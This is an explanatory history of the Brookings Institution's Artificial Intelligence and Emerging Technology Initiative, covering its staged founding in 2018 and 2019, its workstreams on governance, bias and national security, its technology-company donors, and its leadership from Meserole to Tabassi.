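# The Brookings Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative: founding, structure and phases

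## How Brookings founded the initiative, 2017 to 2019

The Brookings Institution coordinates its policy research on AI through its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology (AIET) Initiative. Brookings is a think tank in Washington, D.C., whose scholars study public problems and recommend policies to governments. Donors fund its work through gifts and grants. Brookings traces its founding to 1916 and took its present form in 1927, when, according to its profiles of past leaders, its predecessor organizations merged. The AIET Initiative's founding is harder to date because it happened in stages. In 2018 and 2019, Brookings first announced AI as a theme, then published a series of papers on it, and only after that appointed people to run the work.

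### Programs, centers and initiatives

Brookings divides its research among five programs. Economic Studies works on the American economy, including taxes, debt, jobs and health care costs. Foreign Policy covers security, diplomacy and the major powers. Global Economy and Development deals with poverty, trade and education around the world. Governance Studies looks at American political institutions and at privacy and technology policy. The Metropolitan Policy Program, usually called Brookings Metro, studies cities and regional economies.

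The programs have most of the staff and much of the authority, and a vice president runs each one. Stephanie Aaronson, who headed Economic Studies in 2019, led 60 resident and nonresident scholars, according to Brookings' *2019 Annual Report* (2019). Programs also attract their own funding. In 2019, the foundation Arnold Ventures gave Economic Studies several grants for work on subjects such as student loans and surprise medical bills. When Brookings created two-year fellowships for early- and mid-career scholars, it gave each program two.

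A center belongs to one program and has its own director, a narrower subject and often a donor's name. Metro opened its first center, on the development of neighborhoods and business districts, in 2018 with a gift from Anne and Robert Bass. The head of a program can also run a center within it, as the political scientist Darrell West did in 2018. *How the Innovation Economy Leads to Growth* (West, 2018), his written testimony to a congressional committee, gives his titles as vice president of Governance Studies and director of its Center for Technology Innovation (CTI).

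A cross-program initiative instead relies on scholars who keep their posts in their home programs. Brookings' *2017 Annual Report* (2017) describes an existing one on race and economic opportunity, which drew on research from Economic Studies, Governance Studies and Metro. A larger initiative, on China's growing reach, came later. Foreign Policy ran it, the Ford Foundation paid for it, and more than 50 resident and nonresident fellows contributed, with AI among their subjects. Even with a grant, the director of such an initiative presumably cannot hire, promote or redirect most of the scholars it needs, and so depends on the goodwill of the vice presidents who can.

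Brookings also uses the word "initiative" for units within a single program, so the word does not reliably indicate how a unit is organized. The Africa Growth Initiative, for example, belongs to Global Economy and Development.

### Allen, West and the April 2018 report

In October 2017, Brookings named John R. Allen as its next president (Brookings, 2017). Allen was a retired four-star Marine general who had commanded the international force in Afghanistan. He had joined Brookings in 2013 and was a distinguished fellow in Foreign Policy. He succeeded Strobe Talbott on November 6, 2017, and held the post until June 2022, according to his official Brookings biography, *John R. Allen*.

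Allen had already published an article with Amir Husain in July 2017 on "hyperwar", their term for war fought at the speed of automated decisions. On April 24, 2018, less than six months into his presidency of Brookings, he and West published a much broader report, *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*, for policymakers who knew little about the technology. West and Allen (2018) cited a 2017 survey of 1,500 senior American business leaders, in which only 17 percent said they were familiar with AI, and described its uses in finance, national security, health care, criminal justice, transportation and city services.

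Most of the report is a survey of this kind. The argument is in the nine recommendations at the end, several of which ask the federal government to do more:

- Give researchers better access to data while protecting privacy. West and Allen complained that the United States had no coherent data strategy, and offered as a model the National Cancer Institute, which lets certified researchers query health data stripped of patients' identities.
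- Spend more on unclassified AI research, which they put at $1.1 billion a year.
- Train students and workers for an economy that uses AI widely.
- Create a federal advisory committee on AI. A bill in Congress already proposed one, with 540 days to report. West and Allen wanted 180.
- Work with states and cities, which had begun to act by themselves. New York City, for example, was setting up a task force on the algorithms its agencies used.
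- Regulate broad objectives and leave specific algorithms alone.
- Take bias seriously, by extending existing discrimination law to digital platforms.
- Keep humans in a position to oversee and control AI systems.
- Punish malicious uses of AI and strengthen cybersecurity.

The sixth item is the most open to dispute. West and Allen argued that governments that try to open the "black boxes" of individual algorithms will slow innovation, and that the European Union's data protection rules were putting its manufacturers and software designers at a significant disadvantage. Yet in the passage on bias they also called for more transparency about how AI systems operate. These positions conflict somewhat, because a regulator who does not examine an algorithm will find it harder to establish why its results differ between people. Regulators could get around this by testing the system's outputs, but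 West and Allen did not pursue that idea.

Readers could also weigh the case for light regulation against the report's disclosures. Amazon had funded the report, and Allen sat on the board of directors of SparkCognition and the board of advisors of Amida Technology, both of which worked in fields the report discussed. Some passages are also imprecise. For example, West and Allen wrote that stock-trading software in some places got its storage capacity from "quantum bits", but trading systems did not work that way in 2018.

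As with all Brookings publications, the report's conclusions were its authors' own, so the nine recommendations never became a Brookings position that other scholars had to follow. The report did show that the president and the head of Governance Studies were working on AI together. The day after it came out, West testified before Congress's Joint Economic Committee on innovation and growth.

The conference that followed on June 12, 2018 also drew on a small part of Brookings. It was the ninth annual A. Alfred Taubman Forum, which Governance Studies held each year with the Taubman family's support, and West chose AI as that year's topic. The transcript, Brookings' *The Dawn of a New Era* (2018), lists three panels. Allen moderated the one on security. West moderated the one on transportation, health care and resource management, which had speakers from Microsoft, IBM and Intel. Nicol Turner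 Lee, a fellow in Governance Studies, moderated the last, on law and policy. Except for Allen, every Brookings participant on the printed program came from Governance Studies.

West focused the morning on how to get the benefits of AI without the downside. Allen used his panel to raise the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI, which he thought would do much to define "who we are as a people". He also said Brookings was already writing a lot and holding public events, and would do "a lot more in the near future".

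### AI becomes a presidential priority

In 2018 Allen also set three Presidential Research Priorities for the whole institution: the future of the middle class, AI and emerging technology, and American leadership in the 21st century. Brookings said it chose them partly because they were broad enough to need several kinds of expertise, which it had. All three could reshape life in the coming century, involved private as well as public actors, and seemed manageable with the right policies.

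Brookings gave two main reasons for acting on AI in particular. The first was that new technologies were reaching almost every part of society far faster than governments could write rules for them. The second was the range of possible harms, both intended, such as digital surveillance by authoritarian states, and unintended, such as lost jobs and biased algorithms. Brookings also hoped to bridge what it saw as growing divides among industry, civil society and policymakers.

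Allen also had an organizational reason. On October 29, 2018, he told an audience of young foreign policy professionals that think tanks have to be agile. According to the transcript, Brookings' *American Leadership in the 21st Century* (2018), he wanted to concentrate scholars quickly on an emerging issue and to move money within the institution just as fast. This is hard at Brookings, where programs employ the scholars and many donors give to a particular program, center or project. A presidential priority was a way to focus five programs on one subject without reorganizing any of them.

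In practice, Brookings treated its priorities very differently. Economic Studies already had a unit working on the middle class, the Future of the Middle Class Initiative under Richard Reeves. For American leadership, Brookings mostly pointed to essays and projects by its president and Foreign Policy scholars. AI was somewhere in between. The president cared about it and Governance Studies had a technology center, but no unit worked on AI across the programs.

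### The Blueprint papers

The first product to span them was "A Blueprint for the Future of AI", a series of papers that Brookings launched in September 2018. Allen wrote the introduction, which the research blog beSpacific reposted as *A blueprint for the future of AI*. In it, he presents the series as part of "a new effort" and says that Brookings intends to be a leader in informing policymakers about emerging technologies. The plan was for scholars to write about how a technology affected the policy area they already knew.

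The series did not require anyone to become an AI specialist or work with another program. By 2019 the papers covered modern cities, access to credit, education and student placement, energy, trade, international relations and national security. These topics look very much like Brookings' existing research agenda with AI added to each item.

Hass and Balin's *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, for example, approaches AI through foreign policy. It starts from the Trump administration's turn to great power competition and the daily comparisons with the Cold War and an arms race that came with it. Ryan Hass was a China specialist who was also leading a dialogue between Americans and Chinese on the risks of AI in the security sector. The byline lists Hass and Balin under the Foreign Policy program and its John L. Thornton China Center, and Hass also under the Center for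 East Asia Policy Studies. The Blueprint appears only in a line saying that the paper is part of the series.

Education came into the series partly through Allen, who as president belonged to no program. In *Why we need to rethink education in the artificial intelligence age*, reposted by the education blog Big Education Ape, he compares AI to electricity, as a technology that makes many others possible, and refers readers to his April report with West. West and Allen had already used the work of Jon Valant, a Brookings education researcher, to show that the algorithms that assign children to schools contain choices about whom to favor. Brookings later used the risks of such algorithms as one of two examples to introduce the series on its web page, *A Blueprint for the Future of AI* (2018).

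The other example was the uneven geography of automation, where the expertise was in Metro. *Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (Muro, Maxim and Whiton 2019), published in January 2019, covered some 800 occupations from 1980 to 2016 and looked ahead to 2030. According to *Automation and AI will disrupt the American labor force* (Maxim and Muro 2019), which summarized the findings a month later, the next phases of automation looked manageable for most workers, but about a quarter of the workforce, some 36 million people, faced high exposure. Mark Muro also found that ten large metropolitan areas had taken half of all new technology jobs between 2015 and 2017. This was probably the most substantial empirical work on AI at Brookings in this period, but the 2019 annual report credited it to Metro, in Metro's own chapter, and did not mention it in the pages on the AI priority.

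Governance Studies contributed through CTI, whose scholars wrote for an ongoing essay series on AI across policy areas, according to Brookings' *TechTank in 2018* (2018), a year-end review on the center's blog. The roles of the other two programs, Global Economy and Development and Economic Studies, are less clear. Global Economy and Development regularly covers trade. Access to credit is close to Economic Studies' work on financial regulation, although a fellow in Governance Studies was also researching bias in lending. The clearest example of related work by an Economic Studies scholar is Marcus Casey's research on how automation affects the middle class, but he did it with Reeves's initiative, which came under a different presidential priority.

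At this stage, "cross-program" therefore meant only that the papers shared a label and an introduction by the president. Scholars wrote them separately, within their own fields. This was quick to organize and let them write about what they knew, but it left nobody responsible for reconciling the papers or deciding which questions they had missed.

### When the initiative began

When Brookings (2025) announced a new director in January 2025, it stated that the initiative "was established in 2018". Documents from the time show that the presidential priority and the Blueprint series both date from that year, but the evidence that an initiative with a staff existed by then is weaker.

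The staffed version of the initiative was still forming when Brookings prepared its 2019 annual report. Brookings wrote that it "has launched" the AIET Initiative, but described most of the organization in the future tense. The initiative would start several workstreams, or lines of research under a named scholar. The one on national security would start "later in the year" under Chris Meserole, a fellow in Foreign Policy, but a photo caption on the next page identifies him as already leading it. The text and captions may have been written at different times, which would fit a structure that was changing while the report was being prepared.

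*Dr. Chris Meserole*, an undated biography from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, describes Meserole as deputy director of the AIET Initiative. The 2019 annual report introduces him only as a fellow with a workstream.

Brookings probably announced the theme and began the publications in 2018, then put together the staffed initiative in 2019. The 2025 date is defensible if the president's announcement counts as the founding, but misleading if it suggests that a working unit existed from the start. The four scholars Brookings named to the work all came from Governance Studies or Foreign Policy, a smaller part of the institution than the Blueprint had drawn on.

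## The workstreams of 2019 and 2020

Brookings planned four parts for the staffed initiative. Darrell West would lead work on AI governance, Nicol Turner Lee on AI and bias, and Chris Meserole on AI and national security. The fourth was the Global Democracies and Emerging Technology Project under Alina Polyakova, a Foreign Policy fellow who studied Russia, European populism and the political effects of new technology. Her project seems to have started separately, since Brookings wrote in 2019 that the initiative would "encompass" it and launch the other three as new workstreams.

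Brookings wanted the workstreams to follow questions about technology and policy "in near real-time". All three were running by the time Brookings published its *2020 Annual Report* (2020), which treats 2020 as the initiative's first year and looks ahead to its second. That fits a start in 2019 or 2020 better than the 2018 founding date that Brookings gave later.

### Governance and bias

West ran the AI Governance workstream from Governance Studies. According to *AI Governance*, the Brookings web page for the workstream's papers, authors from inside or outside Brookings would identify the main questions of governance and norms that AI raises and propose remedies. The papers covered subjects from facial recognition to health insurance and liability law.

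The papers that Brookings singled out in 2020 were mostly about regulation in general. Two looked for lessons on regulating AI, one in history and the other in public opinion. Another dealt with privacy, and a fourth argued for transparency requirements. That proposal went further than West and Allen's 2018 report, which mainly recommended that governments leave individual algorithms alone. A transparency requirement makes companies explain their systems whether or not they want to. The series West ran could therefore include proposals that went beyond his own.

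West's workstream also held a public forum on predictive analytics in criminal justice and private meetings, including a roundtable with Lynne Parker of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Brookings called these gatherings "high-impact" but did not name a decision they changed. It writes its annual reports partly to thank donors, so the lists of papers and events in them are better evidence than the claims of impact.

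AI and Bias had a narrower focus on how automated decisions can treat people unfairly. Turner Lee led it from CTI, the technology center in Governance Studies, and became the center's director around the same time. Hiring is a typical case, since employers use software to sort applicants, and software trained on past hiring can learn past prejudices. The workstream published papers on bias in algorithmic hiring, fairness in algorithmic decisions more broadly, and the questions policymakers should ask about police use of facial recognition.

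One of its blog posts came closer to the promised near real-time work. In April 2020, John Villasenor and Virginia Foggo, both of the UCLA School of Law, argued that a rule proposed by the federal housing department (HUD) could worsen housing discrimination by algorithms. The rule was not yet final, so their argument had a chance of affecting the outcome.

The workstream's scholars also briefed the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies. In February 2020 Makada Henry-Nickie, a fellow in Governance Studies, testified before a House task force on AI in financial services. Brookings counted her testimony among the workstream's achievements. But she had already studied how financial technology affects bias in lending in Brookings' initiative on race and economic opportunity, so the workstream relied partly on expertise built up in another unit.

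Brookings mentioned West and Allen's book *Turning Point: Policymaking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) in a photo caption but did not list it among the workstreams' products. The book is easier to understand as a continuation of their work together on the April 2018 report than as part of the workstreams.

### National security and the export of surveillance

Meserole, a fellow in Foreign Policy, built the AI and National Security workstream around outside partners. It produced an edited volume, *The Global Race for Technological Superiority*, with the Italian Institute for International Political Studies in Milan. It then developed a series of papers on Chinese AI and other emerging technologies with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. People from the defense community and universities wrote the papers.

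Polyakova's project had no equivalent list of products, but in August 2019 she and Meserole, both among the initiative's leaders, published a policy brief. *Exporting digital authoritarianism* (Polyakova and Meserole, 2019) examined how authoritarian governments use digital technology to watch, repress and manipulate people at home and abroad. The brief's pages carry the name of "Democracy & Disorder", a project of their own program, Foreign Policy, on competition between democracies and authoritarian powers.

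Polyakova and Meserole began with a 2010 speech in which Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, argued that the spread of the internet would lead to more freedom. They thought China had shown otherwise. The Chinese government put the internet under state control in 1996, when only 150,000 people in China were online, and by 2019 more than sixty agencies oversaw it. The government had also built a national network of surveillance cameras.

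AI makes such a network far more useful, because human staff cannot watch that many screens. The Chinese company SenseTime wanted to build a system that could identify and track people across 100,000 high-resolution video feeds at once. At a concert in Jiangxi province in May 2018, facial recognition software picked out a suspected fugitive in a crowd of 60,000, and police arrested him within minutes.

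Polyakova and Meserole thought the Chinese government would miss its 2020 targets for putting cameras in all public spaces and for creating a national "social credit" score. They were most worried about Xinjiang, in western China. At checkpoints there, police often took Uighurs' DNA and scanned their eyes, and could make them install spyware on their phones. Camps and prisons in the region held up to a million people.

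They also saw a danger that China would sell these tools abroad. They counted at least 18 countries that used Chinese surveillance and monitoring systems, and at least 36 governments that had held Chinese-led training on "new media" or "information management". In Ecuador, for example, the intelligence services received footage from the government's 4,300 cameras.

Russia's model was cheaper and relied more on repressive laws and on intimidating internet providers, companies and civil society groups. Russia mainly exported techniques for spreading disinformation. Polyakova and Meserole thought that this approach might prove more adaptable than China's in the long run, because many more countries have resources comparable to Russia's than to China's.

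They recommended that the United States and other democracies:

- tighten export controls on technologies that help digital authoritarianism;
- impose sanctions on governments that practice it and on their suppliers;
- offer a democratic way of governing digital technology that can compete with the authoritarian ones, and write a code of conduct for it;
- make the public more aware of information manipulation, including by teaching young people to think critically about what they see online.

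An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, disputed the wider idea that China is exporting authoritarianism. It accepted that China subsidizes and sells surveillance technology, but distinguished this from a dedicated effort to remake other countries in China's image. It argued that local politics explains better than Chinese strategy why governments want the technology and how they use it.

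The export figures do not settle the disagreement, because a count of 18 countries shows where governments use Chinese systems but not whether those governments became more repressive as a result. The answer affects how well the recommendations would work, since if demand is mostly local, export controls help only where buyers and their suppliers have no good substitute. Polyakova and Meserole noted that some Chinese surveillance products still relied on Western semiconductors and sensors, which is some reason to expect controls to have an effect. A democratic alternative might attract governments that want affordable infrastructure, but it would have little appeal to those that want to monitor their opponents.

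### The other three programs

The 2019 plan gave no named role to Economic Studies, Global Economy and Development, or Metro. The first two got a chance to take part during the next year through a fund of Allen's, the President's Special Initiatives Fund, for which scholars submitted competing proposals. Brookings reported that the fund had seeded "workstreams on artificial intelligence" by Sanjay Patnaik, the new director of the Center on Regulation and Markets in Economic Studies, and by Joshua Meltzer, a senior fellow in Global Economy and Development who studied how AI and data were changing trade.

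Yet in the same annual report's account of the AIET Initiative, Brookings counted only the three workstreams under West, Turner Lee and Meserole. It did not mention Patnaik or Meltzer, perhaps because their projects were too new or because Brookings thought of them as separate. It also left out Polyakova's project but included its subject, saying the initiative would now focus on how democracies could govern AI responsibly and counter its use by illiberal regimes.

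Metro had no AI workstream, but it did its own work on technology policy. Mark Muro and Robert Atkinson, the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, proposed that Congress choose eight to ten metropolitan areas and give each a large package of federal support for innovation. Senators Chris Coons and Dick Durbin then introduced a bill that, according to Brookings, took "clear inspiration" from the proposal. Global Economy and Development began working with a Japanese research institute on a book about how emerging technologies could help meet the United Nations' development goals. Brookings credited both projects to the programs, not the initiative.

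The workstreams seem to have recruited more easily from outside Brookings than from its other programs. Meserole worked with institutes in Milan and at Georgetown, and the AI and Bias workstream published authors from law schools. A likely reason is that scholars in those programs already had research agendas and funders, while outside authors needed only an invitation.

Allen could not assign people to the work. Brookings said that his priorities influenced the programs' research agendas but did "not dictate them". He could offer money and publicity, but the programs had larger budgets. In the year to June 2020, Brookings spent $6.0 million on all of its "institutional initiatives", a category that presumably included this one, while spending by the five programs ranged from $8.5 million at Metro to $16.6 million at Economic Studies.

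### Technology companies as donors

Brookings credited "substantial support" from Microsoft in 2020 with allowing it to set up the initiative quickly and achieve results across the three workstreams. In the same period it launched TechStream, an online forum about the policy implications of new technologies. For the second year, it planned to add scholars and expand administration and communications.

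Brookings did not say how much of Microsoft's money went to the initiative. Its donor lists give only a range for each donor's total contributions to the institution, including contracts and gifts in kind. The table shows some of the technology companies and one company foundation on the lists.

| Donor | July 2018 to June 2019 | July 2019 to June 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | $500,000–$999,999 | $2,000,000 and above |
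| Google | $250,000–$499,999 | $250,000–$499,999 |
| Facebook | $25,000–$49,999 | $250,000–$499,999 |
| Intel | $250,000–$499,999 | $50,000–$99,999 |
| IBM International Foundation | $100,000–$249,999 | $100,000–$249,999 |
| Amazon | $50,000–$99,999 | $100,000–$249,999 |
| Apple | $50,000–$99,999 | $25,000–$49,999 |
| DJI | $250,000–$499,999 | Not named |
| Palantir | $50,000–$99,999 | Not named |
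| Twitter | $50,000–$99,999 | Not named |
| Salesforce | Not named | $50,000–$99,999 |

Microsoft's total at least doubled, and in the second year it was the only technology company among the seven donors in the top range. If Microsoft gave close to $2 million, that was still a small part of Brookings' income, since grants, contracts and contributions came to $63.0 million that year. The contribution mattered much more to the AIET Initiative, because Microsoft was the only company Brookings named as a supporter of it.

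This creates an obvious conflict of interest, because Microsoft sells AI products and the initiative published recommendations on how governments should regulate AI. Facial recognition was one of the initiative's subjects, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had already discussed its challenges with West at a Brookings event. A company can influence research without asking for a particular conclusion, because its money helps determine which subjects get staff and attention. In Brookings' favor, it published its plan for the three workstreams in 2019, before the support it reported in 2020. But Microsoft was already a large donor when the plan came out, so the timing does not rule out influence on the plan.

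DJI, a Chinese drone maker, gave Brookings at least $250,000 in the year before Polyakova and Meserole called for sanctions on firms that supply digital authoritarianism. The donation evidently did not stop them, although drones were only a minor part of their subject.

Brookings' stated protection against donor influence is its board of trustees. In 2020, Brookings wrote that the board meets three times a year, oversees the institution's finances and "safeguards the independence of its scholars' work". Some trustees are major donors themselves, which weakens this safeguard. The family foundation of Glenn Hutchins, the board's co-chair, donated in the same top range as Microsoft. Outsiders could more easily check a published rule on what funders may see or change before a paper comes out, but the annual report does not describe one.

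## Chris Meserole's leadership, 2019 to 2023

Chris Meserole led the national security workstream and eventually ran the whole initiative as well. He had arrived at Brookings in 2015 while finishing a doctorate at the University of Maryland. He had two theology degrees from Yale and had built apps on Twitter's early programming interfaces. He became a fellow in Foreign Policy in 2017 and remained one throughout his time at the initiative, which was designed to work across programs.

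### From deputy to director

Meserole was deputy director from 2019, according to CVs that Brookings posted in January and April 2020, and he still used that title on July 3, 2020. A CV that Brookings posted in January 2021 lists him as director of research and policy since 2020, so his title changed in the second half of 2020.

It is unclear when he became simply "director". Brookings' *Chris Meserole*, its page on him as a former expert, and Lawfare's *Chris Meserole*, an undated contributor's note, both give that title without dates. Brookings' *Annual Report 2022* (2022) identifies Jessica Brandt, a fellow, as the initiative's policy director. If she took over the policy half of his old title, he was probably director by the end of 2022.

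Meserole was a deputy, but no Brookings document from 2019 or 2020 seems to name a director. The annual reports name the president who set the priority and the scholars who led the workstreams, but nobody in between. Allen may have acted as director in practice, or Brookings may have left the post empty. Meserole is the most senior person known to have held a title in the initiative in those years.

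The staff seems to have been small. Besides Meserole and Brandt, only Derek Belle, the assistant director, is known to have held an AIET title in this period.

By August 2020 the initiative had a mission statement, a copy of which survives on the page *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative* at AllSides, a website that rates the political leanings of news sources. The initiative aimed "to advance good governance of transformative new technologies". Its staff wanted new policies and norms to reflect economic and national security, transparency, fairness and inclusion, and they planned to identify governance models and best practices that would help society benefit from AI while managing the risks. The statement was broad enough to cover all three workstreams and almost any other topic in technology policy, but it did not mention democracy or authoritarian governments.

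### TechStream

The biggest addition under Meserole was TechStream, an online publication that Brookings launched on April 27, 2020. Brookings published it and had the final say over what appeared, but the initiative's staff did much of the work. Meserole wrote the launch statement and, that July, announced a weekly newsletter in *Introducing the Brookings TechStream newsletter* (2020). Brookings' *About TechStream* listed Belle as the contact for people who wanted to contribute.

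Meserole explained the idea on a Brookings podcast in May. In the transcript, Brookings' *TechStream* (2020), he describes a gap in expertise and a gap in timing. Technologists often do not know what is politically feasible, and many members of Congress do not understand the products they want to regulate, as he thought their questioning of Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had shown. The timing gap arises because a new product takes a few years to spread, its consequences take a few more to become clear, and governments take a few more to respond. By then up to a decade has passed and the technology has changed. Meserole wanted policymakers and technologists to debate a new technology at the start.

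He had watched this happen with Twitter. In the late 2000s he thought its design rewarded people for taking extreme positions. When commentators began to praise it as a tool for democratic movements, he expected groups such as al-Qaeda to find it useful for the same reasons. The Islamic State later used it to recruit, and Russia exploited social media in the 2016 American election. In a 2018 article in Foreign Policy, he and Alina Polyakova, who later led the initiative's project on democracies, argued that people should think through the effects of new technologies as early as possible. He said TechStream grew out of that article.

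He modeled TechStream on Lawfare, a national security site whose editors attract outside experts. TechStream would do the same for technology policy in general. It was open to people with no connection to Brookings, and fellows at the Aspen Tech Policy Hub, a policy incubator in San Francisco, wrote a series for it, according to Brookings' *Aspen Tech Policy Hub*.

One of the first pieces shows how this was supposed to work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google were developing a contact-tracing system. Phones would use Bluetooth to record other phones nearby, so that people could be warned if someone they had been near tested positive. Ashkan Soltani, a technologist, Ryan Calo, a lawyer, and Carl Bergstrom, an epidemiologist, argued that contact-tracing apps carried significant risks, including to privacy. Meserole disagreed with part of this, and said on the podcast that Apple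 and Google had done "a pretty good job". But he still ran the piece, before the apps were in wide use, when the companies could still change the design.

Later pieces did not always come so early. The last four in Brookings's archive appeared between December 2022 and March 2023 and covered AI in the Chinese military, a Russian hacking conference, the use of memes in the war in Ukraine, and the effects of generative AI on democratic engagement. The piece on generative AI came out less than four months after the release of ChatGPT, close to what Meserole had promised. The pieces on Russia and Ukraine look more like ordinary commentary on current events.

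TechStream had also slowed down. In May 2020 its home page was full of recent work, but its last four pieces came out about a month apart. The newest is dated March 21, 2023, so TechStream probably stopped publishing that spring, about seven months before Meserole's next job was announced. Brookings has since archived it.

### Extremism, disinformation and surveillance

Meserole did much of his other work with groups outside the initiative. Between 2019 and 2020 he was a principal investigator of a Brookings working group on disinformation. In 2019 he wrote two pieces with Daniel Byman on how technology companies should deal with terrorism, one about white supremacists and the other about government lists of terrorist organizations.

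He also joined the advisory network of the Christchurch Call, which began after the 2019 mosque attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand, as an effort by governments and technology companies to remove terrorist content from the internet. From 2020 he helped lead a working group for the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies had founded. According to a later Federation of American Scientists biography, *Executive Director, Frontier Model Forum*, this was the first global group to bring different kinds of organizations together on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism. At the Christchurch Call's 2022 summit, he opened the session on algorithmic transparency.

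In July 2020, Meserole testified on "Technological Surveillance of Religion in China" before the U.S. Commission on International Religious Freedom, a federal advisory body. The topic was closely related to his 2019 brief with Polyakova on digital authoritarianism.

Meserole's work on extremism overlaps with his work on authoritarian surveillance. According to his biography at the RESOLVE Network, a research group on violent extremism, authoritarian governments often use AI against their people "under the pretext of 'countering extremism'". A democracy that wants platforms to find and remove terrorist content therefore has to ask for tools that other governments could use against dissidents or believers. Meserole's answer was to develop democratic models of digital governance that would improve security online without giving up liberal values. That goal is reasonable but hard to specify,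 because software that finds recruitment videos may differ little from software that finds banned sermons.

He also organized an unofficial dialogue between Americans and Chinese on AI and national security, with a focus on safety and testing. This work was closer to his next job than anything else he did at Brookings. The dialogue may be the same one that his colleague Ryan Hass led.

### From AI to democracy

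The annual reports suggest that the initiative shifted towards security and democracy. In 2020 Brookings mostly described the three workstreams, two of which dealt with regulation and bias, and only at the end called the governance of AI "the defining challenge democratic societies now face". In 2022 it opened its pages on technology with almost the same point, that democracies had to govern technology in a way that reinforced liberal values "while outcompeting authoritarian models".

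The examples changed too. The only research that Brookings credited to a member of the initiative's staff in 2022 was "Winning the Web", a paper by Brandt and co-authors on how the Chinese government exploits search results to shape views of Xinjiang and COVID-19. Brookings presented it as part of a new project, the Global Forum on Democracy and Technology, which was to develop shared practices for democratic countries. Brookings also wrote that the paper "preceded shifts in major search engines" and counted this as evidence of the project's impact, though the order of events does not show that the paper caused the shifts.

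Some of this clearly came from Meserole. He was working on AI in war and on disinformation before he held any post in the initiative. The 2020 annual report also resembles his writing. In the launch statement for TechStream, he wrote that technology had "pulled upstream" questions that political institutions used to settle. The annual report describes technology companies as governing through code "far upstream from the traditional policymaking process". He may have drafted the passage, or someone else may have borrowed from him.

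He was not the only cause, though, since Brandt's research was her own and Washington was moving in the same direction. President Biden held a Summit for Democracy in December 2021, and his administration and 60 partners later issued a declaration on the future of the internet. Two of the declaration's lead architects came to Brookings in June 2022 as guests of CTI, the technology center in Governance Studies, rather than of the AIET Initiative.

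Brookings as a whole did not narrow its work on technology either. In the same 2022 pages, it credited Nicol Turner Lee's work on racial bias in algorithms to her role as director of CTI, without mentioning the AI and Bias workstream. Its most concrete claim of influence was that a proposal for regional innovation centers by Mark Muro of Brookings Metro had "directly informed" a new $10 billion federal program. Work on international cooperation over AI appeared in another chapter. The programs seem to have kept studying bias and economics, but increasingly under their own names, leaving security and democracy as the subjects most visibly attached to the initiative.

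The shift may not have lasted. "Technology" was one of seven themes in the 2022 annual report. In Brookings' *2023 Annual Report* (2023), which covers the year to June 2023, "AI and Technology Innovation" was one of nine, and the interim president listed the rise of AI among the year's major developments. Brookings had changed its emphasis, but this does not show that the initiative's own research changed.

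### Allen's resignation

The initiative lost its sponsor on June 12, 2022, when Allen resigned as president of Brookings during a federal investigation into whether he had illegally lobbied for Qatar. *Brookings president resigns amid FBI probe on secret lobbying for Qatar* (Suderman and Mustian, 2022) reported that Brookings had put him on leave earlier that week, the day after the Associated Press revealed that the FBI had seized his electronic data.

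The allegations concerned events in June 2017, when Qatar was in a diplomatic crisis with its neighbors and Allen was not yet president of Brookings. An FBI agent wrote in an affidavit that Allen had advised Qatari officials on how to influence American policy and had promoted Qatar's views to the White House and Congress. The agent saw "substantial evidence" that Allen had knowingly broken a foreign lobbying law, and also accused him of making false statements and withholding documents. Allen denied wrongdoing. Qatar had long been a major donor to Brookings, although Allen had decided in 2019 to take no new money from Qatar.

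The investigation ended without charges. On January 31, 2023, Allen's lawyer, David Schertler, said that the Justice Department had closed it. The department declined to comment, but an unnamed law enforcement official confirmed the decision, according to an Associated Press report carried by Courthouse News. *Justice Department closes foreign lobbying investigation into retired Marine general*, by Mallonee for CNN, quotes the lawyer's statement, which ruled out charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act "or any other law". These reports do not connect the case to the AIET Initiative.

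Allen's departure could still have hurt the initiative, which owed some of its publicity and funding to its place among his priorities. Amy Liu, who had run Brookings Metro, succeeded him as interim president. Her priorities were to increase the impact of Brookings' work, make the institution a better workplace, and strengthen trust in it, partly by updating the policies that protect research independence. None of these was a research subject, and the 2022 annual report has no chapter on presidential priorities.

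Even so, the initiative kept its name and staff. In that same report, Brookings praised it for having "driven impact" at the local, national and global levels since 2019, and the initiative's web page, *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology*, lists new work up to January 2025. It is harder to tell whether the initiative kept its funding. TechStream stopped publishing nine months after Allen left, which might reflect a smaller budget, but there are no published figures for the initiative to confirm this or rule it out.

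### The move to the Frontier Model Forum

On October 25, 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Meserole would be the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) gives the date. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, his job was to help it:

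- advance research on AI safety;
- identify best practices for frontier models;
- share knowledge with policymakers, academics and civil society;
- support the use of AI against society's biggest problems.

The four companies also announced a fund of more than $10 million, financed jointly with several philanthropists and foundations. It would support independent researchers, mainly to develop ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. Amazon and Meta had joined the Forum by 2024, according to *Chris Meserole*, a speaker biography from BBB National Programs.

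The job suited someone who had spent years arguing that experts should examine a technology before it spreads. But Microsoft, which had supported the initiative, was now helping to fund Meserole's new employer. There is no sign that the donation led to the job, and his work with the industry's counterterrorism forum is enough to explain why the companies would want him. The more general concern is that scholars who expect to work for technology companies later have a reason to go easy on them, whether or not those companies are donors.

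Brookings did not announce a new director, Elham Tabassi, until January 2025.

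## Elham Tabassi's relaunch and the overlap with other Brookings work, 2023 to 2026

### The gap between directors

About sixteen months passed between the announcement of Meserole's next job and the arrival of a new director in March 2025. Brookings does not seem to have named an acting director in that time. Jessica Brandt, the policy director, also left at some point, but Brookings' page on her as a former expert does not give a date.

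Derek Belle is the most senior person known to have held an AIET title in 2024. He had been promoted from assistant director to associate director by July, and he probably ran the initiative day to day. Valerie Wirtschafter held a joint post as a fellow in Foreign Policy and the initiative. Her subjects include AI-generated content and foreign influence operations online, according to Salzburg Global's *Valerie Wirtschafter*.

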